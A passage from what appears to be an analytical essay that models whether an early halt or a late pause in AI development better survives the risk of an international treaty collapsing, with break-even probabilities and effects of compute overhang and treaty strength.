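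The last two columns are equal when the chance of the treaty collapsing within ten years is about 21%. Given these inputs, an early halt is better if the chance is lower than that, and a late pause is better if it is higher. The estimate of 50% is well above that threshold, so it favours the late pause, which stays ahead until the risk of catastrophe on the way up reaches about 38%.

This depends on lessons from stronger AI carrying over well. If nothing carries over from either weak or strong AI, a late pause with a 50% risk of collapse succeeds only 34% of the time, compared with 42% for the early halt. A fragile treaty therefore justifies waiting only if there is also something useful to learn by waiting.

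The model is slightly biased against the early halt, because it counts time for the late pause only after AI has become more capable, although Plan A's deal must also hold during the climb. Suppose the climb takes five years, researchers make progress during it at the early rate of 0.06, and the 20% danger comes at the end. The late pause then has a 53% chance of success, which is still better than the early halt's 46%, but by a smaller margin.

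Davidson's warning could change the result further. The model counts every collapse as a failure, but people might survive some collapses, and large amounts of unused computing power would make survival less likely. The extra hardware could also make collapse more likely by tempting countries to cheat. That effect alone would erase the late pause's advantage in the table only if it made the late pause's yearly risk of collapse slightly more than double the early halt's.

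A constant risk of collapse also limits how much time an open-ended halt can provide. At a rate of 0.069 per year, a halt would last about 14 years on average and have only a 25% chance of lasting 20. Children born from selected embryos would need roughly 20 years to grow up, so most halts with this risk would end before those children could contribute to alignment.

People who want an early halt therefore have the most to gain from a stronger treaty. In the table, cutting the ten-year risk of collapse from 50% to 25% raises the late pause's chance of success by 11 percentage points. It raises the early halt's chance by about 21 points, whether or not there is slight transfer.
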